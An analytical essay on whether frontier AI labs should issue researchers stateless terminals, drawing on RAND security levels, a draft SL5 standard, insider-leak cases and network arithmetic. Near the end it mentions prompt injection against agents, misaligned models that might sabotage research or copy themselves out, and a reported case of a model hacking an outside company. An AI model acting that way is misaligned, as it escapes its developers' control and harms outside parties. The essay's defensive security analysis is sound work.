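One way to let researchers work on a model without seeing its weights is to give them only functions that the security team has reviewed. A researcher fine-tuning the model, for example, could send data through it and return corrections. These functions need careful design, because if one returned a single weight on request, somebody could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

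Another option is to let researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limit how much data can come out. RAND suggests a total limit of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, which is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

RAND's other example is much looser. Up to 50 researchers could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month:

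50 researchers × 1 gigabyte × 12 months = 600 gigabytes a year

That is 60% of a one-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take the whole model in 20 months. RAND also advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of its files, because a less precise copy, or only part of the model, may still work well. On that assumption, the attacker would need only two months, while a single dishonest researcher would need more than eight years. The quota therefore protects much better against one insider than against someone who has broken into the login system.

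These limits also affect where a terminal could connect. An allowance of 400 kilobytes an hour is less than one kilobit per second. The screen image counts as output too, so a remote desktop running at a modest one megabit per second would use up the hour's allowance in about three seconds. The researcher's desktop would therefore have to be on a different machine, which the researcher could use to send code to the protected server and receive small results.

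RAND's third option is an isolated room where staff can read the weights freely on a computer with no outside network and no working USB or Bluetooth connections. Guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND would limit this access to 50 people. The room resembles a classified computer room more than a terminal system, and it could use ordinary PCs.

Another SL3 rule is that nobody should have persistent access for sensitive work, such as using the weights directly or editing the code that controls access to them. RAND's example is viewing code through a web page instead of keeping a local copy. That resembles working from a terminal, but the rule doesn't require a lab to keep all its source code off laptops.

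RAND gives the Chromebook as an example, at SL4, of a device that offers attackers few ways in. A Chromebook, a laptop built mainly around a web browser, normally keeps some files locally, so it isn't stateless. RAND seems to be concerned here with the amount of software on the device, not its storage. A zero client has even less software. But RAND also wants an audit of the source code of all hardware used on devices at this level, and a zero client's firmware belongs to its manufacturer. A lab would need the manufacturer's cooperation before it could count the terminal's simplicity as an advantage.

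For SL5, RAND adds supervised access for everyone, regular device inspections and hardware changes that disable most communication. Staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Insights: encrypted copies, then approved offices

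RAND is more tolerant of local copies of algorithmic insights. At level 2, a researcher may keep a copy of a code repository on a laptop if the disk is encrypted and the company can manage the device and wipe it remotely. RAND calls isolating these insights completely "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible" because they are so widely spread, but it still advises labs to use central repositories and reduce the number of devices that hold copies.

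The rules become much stricter at level 3. Researchers can't use their own devices for this work, even if a remote desktop would make that possible. By contrast, Options lets its financial customers connect from personal devices.

At the same level, labs should disable unused USB ports and ban removable storage, with a few monitored exceptions. They should also limit or block screenshots, printing and copying to programs they don't manage. These limits apply to both remote desktops and local computers, so a lab that bought terminals would still have to set up the limits on its servers.

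RAND also covers the hidden copies of data that an ordinary PC makes. At level 3, computers should not hibernate and should encrypt their swap files. At level 4, they should have no swap files and should encrypt RAM if the hardware supports it. A zero client would automatically meet the rules on hibernation and swap files at the desk. The lab would still need to apply them to the servers running the desktops, but it would have fewer machines to check.

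At RAND's level 4, researchers can connect remotely only from a small number of approved, fixed offices. They can't connect from hotels or shared workspaces, even with a VPN, and apparently can't connect from home either. The rule would apply even if their terminals stored nothing. On location, RAND is stricter with a lab's most sensitive ideas than the US Air Force is with some Secret documents, which staff can read at home on a SecureView laptop.

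RAND would also remove Wi-Fi and keep personal phones and laptops out of secure areas. Staff might have their bags searched on the way out. Developers working with sensitive insights couldn't use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company, although a frontier lab could presumably give them its own model.

RAND's Level 5 prohibits all remote work on these insights. Its list of measures also includes living quarters on site, restrictions on travel and a ban on discussing the insights outside approved areas. Moving data between the most sensitive projects would require two people and a physical storage device. At this level, the type of computer researchers use is a fairly small part of the plan.

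RAND based the 2026 report partly on a workshop and worksheets involving 20 experts. Of the areas of expertise it recorded, eight were in security engineering or security leadership and only one was in AI research. The experts mostly agreed that security was needed and that strict measures would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. With so little expertise in AI research, the panel is a weak basis for estimating how much a new kind of computer would slow that research.

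### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security staff at frontier labs, data centre operators and former government officials advised on the draft. Its acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, but being acknowledged does not imply endorsing everything in the draft.

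The draft puts a lab's most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. The network can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco and data centres elsewhere, so researchers don't have to live near the computers. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between sites, on the same principle as the NSA's nested tunnels.

People may access this network only from inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to standards based on those for SCIFs. A Red Zone normally has no windows. Its entrances have two sets of interlocking doors, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden. Under these rules, a researcher couldn't take a terminal home or even use it in an ordinary part of the office.

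The rules about people may be harder to meet than the rules about buildings. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and someone with that clearance must continuously supervise everyone else. Two authorised people must be there at all times. To have 500 researchers work at Red Zone desks, a lab would have to provide a great many escorts or give nearly all the researchers its highest clearance, which would undermine a system meant to reserve that clearance for a few people.

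The air-gapped network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher can't open a programming tool inside one and try things out. The researcher would write the code elsewhere on the air-gapped network and submit it for testing. The enclave could run it once the lab had approved and digitally signed it.

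The results would return through hardware that limits how fast data can leave, as in RAND's second option for SL3. This works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need; otherwise, the draft calls for other protection. The lab could reduce the traffic by summarising results inside the enclave or leaving out a model's intermediate reasoning.

Researchers would have more freedom outside the enclaves. They could run code that had not passed full human review, but only in a confined environment with few privileges. AI models could run their own experiments under similar restrictions. Anything from the internet, such as a dataset or a software library, would first have to pass screening in a separate area. Programmers who download new libraries every day would probably notice the screening delay more than a change of terminal.

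A zero client could fit this design quite well. It could sit in a Red Zone in San Francisco and show a desktop running in a data centre but outside the Weight Enclaves. The draft doesn't specify whether to use a zero client or a PC, and its list of controls omits SC-25, NIST's optional control on "Thin Nodes".

That omission is very weak evidence of the task force's opinion of terminals. The draft covers only measures that labs must start planning years ahead, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting, and a lab can order terminals much faster than it can build a Red Zone. The complete standard will build on existing government baselines, but SC-25 is in none of NIST's three baselines, so it may not enter the standard that way either.

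The draft also leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable nation-states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Thiergart and colleagues raise this mainly because insecure links could prevent labs from training one model across several sites, but the same doubt presumably applies to a terminal in San Francisco whose desktop runs in a data centre in another state. If the links aren't safe enough, researchers may have to work near the data centre.

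The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web edition on June 4 but kept the version number at 0.1. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, lists projects that include the next edition of the standard and a study of how productive researchers are on an air-gapped network. Los Alamos published no such measurements when it removed its scientists' disks, so the study could be very useful to labs considering terminals.

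### What the labs have said

Labs publish much less about their researchers' computers than about their models. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures, while others were well behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to phase this out. Any lab that allowed this practice had not met RAND's SL2 rule. Her estimates were informal and based on her contact with the companies, and the situation may have changed since.

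In the same month, Anthropic gave one of the clearest accounts of a lab's own practice when it introduced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It said that access to model weights required approval from two people and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. It also controlled which programs could run on staff computers. This control would have little purpose on a zero client, so at least some staff evidently had more capable machines. Anthropic's policy at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders who had, or could request, continuing access to systems that process weights.

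In June 2024 OpenAI said its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the measures, reported that OpenAI also kept much of its proprietary technology on computers isolated from other networks, used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless staff had explicit approval. The isolated computers could have been servers, PCs or both, so the article doesn't establish which devices researchers had on their desks.

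The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, recommend security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. The framework doesn't specify a type of computer, and these recommendations don't show that every researcher already works at those levels of security.

Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 of the company's documents. According to US prosecutors, the engineer, Linwei Ding, copied information from Google's files into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

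A terminal would have blocked the first step as Ding carried it out, because it would have had no local Notes app to copy into. He might still have used a similar program on the remote desktop and uploaded the PDFs from there. The limits on outgoing data that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are aimed at that second step, but 500 documents would fall far below a limit based on the size of model weights. A list of approved internet addresses would be more useful, provided it didn't include the cloud service he used.

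Some labs are also involved in planning for SL5. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors, describes the task force building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. This work is for future systems and doesn't mean that any lab has moved its researchers into Red Zones.

No frontier lab has publicly reported giving its researchers zero clients. Some may use them without disclosing it, since details of their equipment could help attackers, and RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive. Much AI research already runs on remote servers because a laptop can't train a large model, but this doesn't require zero clients, and a researcher can use those servers from a laptop that also holds code, notes and saved passwords.

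## Would the same approach work for AI research?

Companies that sell terminals already recommend them for AI developers. IGEL complains that conventional laptops and desktops allow "persistent local storage, unrestricted software installation, and inconsistent security postures". Those are faults of a badly managed laptop, since a company can encrypt the disk and decide which programs may run. A more interesting argument is that intelligence analysts, weapons scientists and traders had secrets to protect and demanding work to do, and they managed with little or no storage at their desks, so AI researchers could too.

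For this to follow, five things have to be true of an AI lab:

1. Its valuable assets can stay on servers.
2. Its researchers can do their work through a screen.
3. The network behind the terminals is closed to outsiders.
4. Staff will accept the restrictions.
5. Terminals stop the attackers the lab is worried about.

The answers may differ between employees and between assets, and the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

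### What a terminal would take off the desk

Model weights should already be on servers, and a lab that still allows local copies can ban them without buying terminals. Terminals would therefore add protection mainly for code and credentials. A saved access key of a few dozen characters may open a repository with years of work in it. If the code and keys are on a server, someone who steals the device gets very little, and the security team has fewer places to check.

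The argument applies less well to algorithmic insights, because a researcher who understands a new training method still remembers it after leaving work. The experts RAND consulted were most worried about human intelligence threats, which include bribery, planted job candidates and careless conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

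However, an idea is often worth less without its implementation. RAND contrasts a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. A competitor who hears about the pipeline still has to build it. Hardly anyone could memorise 30,000 lines, but at 50 lines to a screen, an employee could capture them in 600 photographs, or in ten minutes of video at one screen per second. A terminal therefore protects a large codebase well only in a room without cameras.

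Slowing a thief down can still be worthwhile. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and some insights give an advantage for only weeks. If an employee needs two months to collect what they could otherwise copy to a memory stick in a minute, a short-lived trick may be out of date by the time it reaches a competitor. The delay is much less useful for protecting a discovery that stays valuable for years.

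### Research through a screen

Analysts and traders mostly use finished applications, so their experience is weak evidence about people who write and test code all day. The Los Alamos scientists are a better comparison because they wrote simulation code, although their diskless machines may have done some computing locally. Quantitative researchers are also a close comparison, but the best evidence from finance comes from other programmers, at United Overseas Bank and QuantumRoot, who write software on remote desktops.

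AI research may be easier to move to zero clients than classified work or trading, because much of it already runs on a cluster. A researcher changes some code, starts a job and later reads the logs and graphs.

A terminal doesn't require the standard desktop that an intelligence analyst uses. Researchers might object to that desktop because it would be useless for the untidy part of their job. Someone testing an idea may install three new libraries in a morning, rewrite a tool for a single experiment and abandon it by the evening. The lab can instead give each researcher a remote workstation, let them install what they like on it, and restrict what that machine can reach. If an experiment wrecks the machine, the researcher can start again from a clean copy.

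Some work will be hard to do on a terminal whatever the lab does. People who connect experimental hardware need it beside them, and a remote desktop doesn't work on a flight without internet. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to its weights. The draft SL5 standard's ban on interactive coding near the weights would probably slow them down much more than using a terminal would.

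The record suggests that researchers could do most of their work on stateless terminals. How much productivity they would lose is unsettled, but even a small loss would matter. In a lab of 2,000 people, a 1% loss equals the work of 20.

### The internet behind the desktop

The Defense Intelligence Agency put its terminals on classified networks in guarded buildings. There were already few ways to get a file out, and the terminals removed one of them. An AI lab downloads outside code, uses cloud services and serves customers over the internet. If a research desktop can reach the internet, an employee can upload files from it, as Sergey Aleynikov did at Goldman Sachs.

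Malware can also come in through outside software packages. On May 11, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files in 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a free set of tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and that the attackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories.

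Terminals might not have prevented this, even though the malware landed on employees' devices. With terminals, those employees would presumably have installed the same packages on their remote desktops, and the malware would have run there, perhaps with the same access to the repositories.

Tighter control of outside code would have been more useful. At level 3, RAND recommends that developers open unfamiliar code in a separate environment and pin important projects to reviewed versions of libraries. A lab could also cut its research desktops off from the internet and supply libraries from an internal copy. It could hold back each new release for a few days, in the hope that someone else would find any malware first. This would also delay security fixes, so the lab would need a way to speed those through.

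Researchers would still want the web. Terminals on classified networks can show two desktops side by side, and a lab could use the same setup. One desktop would hold the lab's code and have no internet connection, and the other would be a disposable virtual machine with a browser and no access to the code. A one-way clipboard like QuantumRoot's would let researchers copy examples from websites into the code desktop.

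Terminals can therefore be worthwhile in a lab less isolated than SIPRNet. But most of the benefit comes from dividing the network. A lab that bought terminals and left every desktop with unrestricted internet access would get little of the protection despite most of the inconvenience.

### Clearances, contracts and job offers

People with security clearances expect restrictions. The government investigates them before they start, can end their careers by withdrawing the clearance, and can send them to prison for a long time if they leak. A weapons designer who dislikes working on diskless computers also has few other places to work, while an AI researcher may have offers from several companies that provide laptops.

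Lab employees face legal penalties too. US law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. But these laws are hard to use against someone who changes jobs and remembers what they learned, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

Labs can do some of their own vetting. For the two highest of their five internal clearances, Thiergart and colleagues propose interviews with the employee and with people who know them. They call the scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance but leave open whether it would be enough without the government's help. At level 4, RAND would also limit foreign travel and require some staff to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. These demands would impose much more on staff than an unfamiliar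 computer would.

A lab's managers may still fear that their best people will leave. The banks' experience is somewhat reassuring, because traders can also find work elsewhere, and at several firms they hardly noticed that their PCs were gone. However, those traders kept fast machines and their usual programs. A lab that gave its researchers slow, shared desktops could expect some to resign or to quietly paste code into personal accounts.

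Starting before an emergency would help. If volunteers use terminals for six months, the lab has time to solve the problems with home working and awkward tools one by one. A lab that makes the change in the week after a theft will probably forbid whatever doesn't work. Recruitment would also be easier if competitors adopted similar rules at the same time, since researchers couldn't avoid the rules by changing jobs.

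### Three attackers

Terminals add little protection against an ordinary thief if a lab already encrypts its laptops' disks. They help more if the thief grabs a laptop while it is unlocked, but a lab can reduce that risk by setting screens to lock after a short idle time and by quickly cancelling a stolen laptop's access.

Terminals do more against a malicious employee. A terminal with storage blocked would have closed the main route in three of the nine leaks compared earlier. RAND relies mainly on compartmentalisation to limit what one person can take, dividing sensitive work so that people can open only the parts they need. This is easier to enforce when the files are on servers. An employee who moves to another team loses access to the old project at once, whereas a laptop might still have a copy.

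A powerful state is much harder to stop. RAND's scenario for the strongest attackers is an operation with 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. In the RAND interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI, security and technology, says such states can combine digital, physical and insider attacks, which can defeat even highly protected systems.

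Replacing employees' laptops with terminals would remove one convenient way in for these attackers. They could still infect the remote desktop and, from there, steal an administrator's password or exploit a flaw in the servers.

Terminals could make it easier for a state to attack the lab, because they put everybody's desktop on the same few servers. This is a serious objection, but the lab already has to defend the servers that hold its weights and code, and one more group of servers is probably easier to protect than 2,000 laptops in homes, cafés and airports. The lab should give the desktops different administrators and a different hypervisor from the cluster, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

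Many attacks take far fewer resources than a state has. According to RAND, experts rated attacks that use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems or social engineering (tricking staff into helping) as feasible even for amateurs. A lab that still has these weaknesses would gain more by fixing them than by replacing its laptops.

### A lab of 2,000 people

Suppose a lab has 2,000 people at desks in San Francisco and a computing cluster 2,400 km away, about as far as Dallas. It gives everyone a terminal and runs their desktops in the same data centre as the cluster. At 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, the minimum delay there and back is:

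2 × 2,400 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 24 milliseconds

If the cable's route were 30% longer than that, the delay would be about 31 milliseconds, plus a little for the network equipment. Microsoft publishes the median round-trip times between its cloud regions. These would help a lab estimate the delay on similar routes, though half of the measured times are longer than the median.

Someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds, so an extra 24 milliseconds shouldn't disturb them much. They would be more likely to notice it when scrolling or dragging a window. The delay would add 16% to the total response time of 150 milliseconds that NVIDIA measured in 2016, or 48% if newer equipment responds in only 50 milliseconds.

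The bandwidth depends on what people are looking at. Assume that 80% of them, or 1,600, work at the same time, each with two 4K screens that show mostly text. Assume also that compression reduces each person's display to an average of 5 megabits per second, rising to 20 when much of the picture is moving:

Normal use: 1,600 × 5 megabits = 8 gigabits per second

Heavy use: 1,600 × 20 megabits = 32 gigabits per second

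One 100-gigabit connection could carry either, though the lab would want a second on a different route. The result relies heavily on compression, so a lab should measure its own researchers' screens before ordering the connection. It should also check for brief interruptions, because a two-second pause would freeze 1,600 pointers at once.

The display traffic also creates a security problem. At eight gigabits (one gigabyte) per second, an attacker who could disguise a one-terabyte model as screen images could send it out in about 17 minutes. The desktops therefore have to stay outside the protected area that holds the weights, even if both are in the same building.

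The lab could instead run the desktops in a data centre 50 km from the office, which would cut the minimum delay to half a millisecond. This is realistic within one metropolitan area. Equinix's *AMER Region Metro Connect* lists round trips of about 0.4 to 1.2 milliseconds between data centres within Atlanta and within Chicago, measured mostly in 2021.

The 24-millisecond delay would then be between the desktop and the cluster. That makes no difference to a job that runs overnight. But if a program on the desktop reads 1,000 small files from the cluster one after another, it will spend 24 seconds waiting. Inside a single data centre, at the table's assumed half a millisecond per request, it would wait half a second.

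| | Desktops beside the cluster | Desktops near San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay added to each keystroke | 24 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Waiting time for 1,000 small files, one at a time | 0.5 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Display traffic on the long-distance link | 8 to 32 gigabits per second | None |
| If the long-distance link fails | Everyone stops | People can edit code but can't start jobs |
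| Data centres to protect | One | Two |

Nearby desktops look better for people who spend the day editing code, and those who work with large datasets can run their tools on the cluster. But with nearby desktops, the lab has to protect code and credentials in a second place. This would be expensive at SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues require every site on the protected network to meet the same standards.

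### When AI agents write the code

The example assumes that people spend much of the day typing code, which is becoming less common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites the company's stock market prospectus, which says Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, so the 80% and 90% figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

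Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, also do other parts of the research. By September, Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from about zero in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review its work. By June, human review had become the bottleneck in the company's coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

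Directing agents and reviewing their work can be done well from a terminal. The researcher writes a few paragraphs of instructions, and the agent works on a server, where it can continue after the researcher disconnects. The evaluation group METR found that one Anthropic model could keep working for at least 16 hours, according to The Next Web. A delay of 24 milliseconds at the start of such a long task won't be noticeable. But a cheap laptop suits this work equally well, so agents weaken the objection to terminals without giving a lab much reason to choose terminals over laptops.

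AI agents also create risks that a terminal can't limit. An agent on a server may be able to read repositories, start jobs and use credentials without sending anything through the user's terminal. It often has the same access as the person who started it. MIT CSAIL's guidance *Agentic Coding Best Practices* covers agents that connect to research servers through a user's own SSH login, the usual way to control a remote machine.

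According to the guidance, repeated failed logins make the server block the machine the agent is running on, first for two minutes and then for twice as long each time, so the sixth block would last 64 minutes. If a lab ran many researchers' agents on one machine, a single agent that kept retrying could lock all of them out. Giving each agent its own account wouldn't prevent these blocks, but it would let the lab restrict the agent to the files it needs and tell its actions apart from its user's.

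Agents can also help a dishonest employee. RAND warns that an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone who isn't authorised to see it. Even an authorised employee could ask an agent to summarise the most important ideas in a 30,000-line training pipeline. The summary might fit on one page, so the employee could copy it with one photograph instead of 600. Terminals are best at preventing the theft of large collections, so such summaries could remove much of their advantage. The lab would need to control what agents may read and log what people ask them.

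Outsiders may try to manipulate agents by hiding instructions in web pages, datasets or code. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for screening incoming data are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Nevo said in the July 2026 interview with RAND that a frontier model had hacked an outside company that same week to achieve its goals.

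### Three ways to equip the lab

The lab in the example could give terminals to all 2,000 people, or only to a small group, say 100, who can reach the weights or administer the most important systems. Or it could keep managed laptops and move the code to servers.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals for all 2,000 people | No local copies of code at any desk | A central fault or a discontinued product affects everyone |
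| Terminals for about 100 people | Strict protection where a theft would do most harm | Many valuable insights are outside the group |
| Managed laptops with remote development | Least disruption | Malware on a laptop can record code and use its connections |

Giving everyone a terminal is a simple rule, and it works best without exceptions. If 5% of a lab's 2,000 staff kept laptops that could open the same repositories, a determined insider could borrow any of those 100 machines, much as Edward Snowden went back to his old PC. But the lab would also have to buy terminals for recruiters and lawyers who never see its code. And if it chose PCoIP zero clients today, HP's support would end in about three years.

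With remote development, the researcher uses an editor on the laptop to work on files that stay on a server, where the code also runs. The laptop draws each letter immediately, so typing feels normal even when the server is 2,400 km away. The editor holds open files in memory and may save temporary copies, so the lab has to configure it carefully. The lab should also encrypt the laptop's disk, restrict which programs can run and require a hardware security key for logins. The remaining weakness is that these controls run on a machine in the employee's hands, as they did at Citadel when Yihao Pu got around them.

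A small group is easier to equip properly. Its members could work in a guarded room, on a network without internet access, and keep ordinary laptops for email. The sensitive servers would have to refuse connections from those laptops, or people would soon stop going to the room. The group should include administrators who control logins and permissions, because they can give themselves access to almost anything. If terminals made these 100 people 10% slower, the lab would lose the work of ten people, compared with 200 if the whole lab slowed down by the same amount.

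The small group leaves out most of the people who know the lab's methods. The lab can partly answer this objection by moving a whole team into the room while the team works on something unusually valuable. It can't do that for every project, and a terminal protects ideas poorly anyway.

For a lab working towards SL3, managed laptops for most people and terminals for the small group seem the best combination. The case for terminals would be stronger if the lab later moved its research onto an air-gapped network. Its researchers would then have to work in secure rooms and could not take laptops home or connect them to the internet, so terminals would be only slightly less convenient.
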